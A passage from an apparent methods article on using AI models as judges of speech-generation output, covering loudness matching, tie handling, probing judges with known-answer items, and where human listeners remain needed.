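**Loudness matching.** Huo and colleagues advise setting all clips to the same loudness and trimming silence at both ends before comparing them. Both steps take little effort. A tester has to skip them when the request specifies volume or a pause, since matching would erase the difference between a raised voice and a soft one. In that case, software can measure the volume of the original files. Asking the judge to be fair doesn't replace these steps, since telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to disregard length and position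 only reduced its preference for fuller wording from 70.1% to 69.5%.

**Tie options.** *ParaPairAudioBench* shows that merely allowing ties does little. Chandra and colleagues have the judge first decide whether each reply is acceptable, and compare the two only if both are. TRACE, with a rule that a reply with unacceptable delivery cannot pass overall, still named a winner in 48.6% of the S2S-Arena pairs where both replies were bad, compared with 70.7% for Gemini listening to the audio. But on pairs that had a real winner, TRACE was right in 73.5% and the audio judge in 86.7%. Testers who want to know whether any model is good enough should accept this lower accuracy, while those who only want a ranking may not need to.

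The remaining remedy is to test the judge on items with known answers before using it. Besides the perception and mapping probes, a tester can insert a wrong label to see whether the judge copies it, or play two identical clips to see whether it favours one position. These checks have to cover the property the benchmark measures. In tests by Park and colleagues, Audio Flamingo 3 told an angry clip from a neutral one 95% of the time, but when one clip was clean and the other noisy, it always chose the same position.

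Some qualities of speech may need human judges for now. Hume AI's *Real World VoiceEQ*, the live version of its leaderboard, uses software to measure accuracy, timing and acoustics. Model graders, checked against human ratings, assess narrowly defined criteria, and trained listeners rate naturalness, expression and fit to the context.
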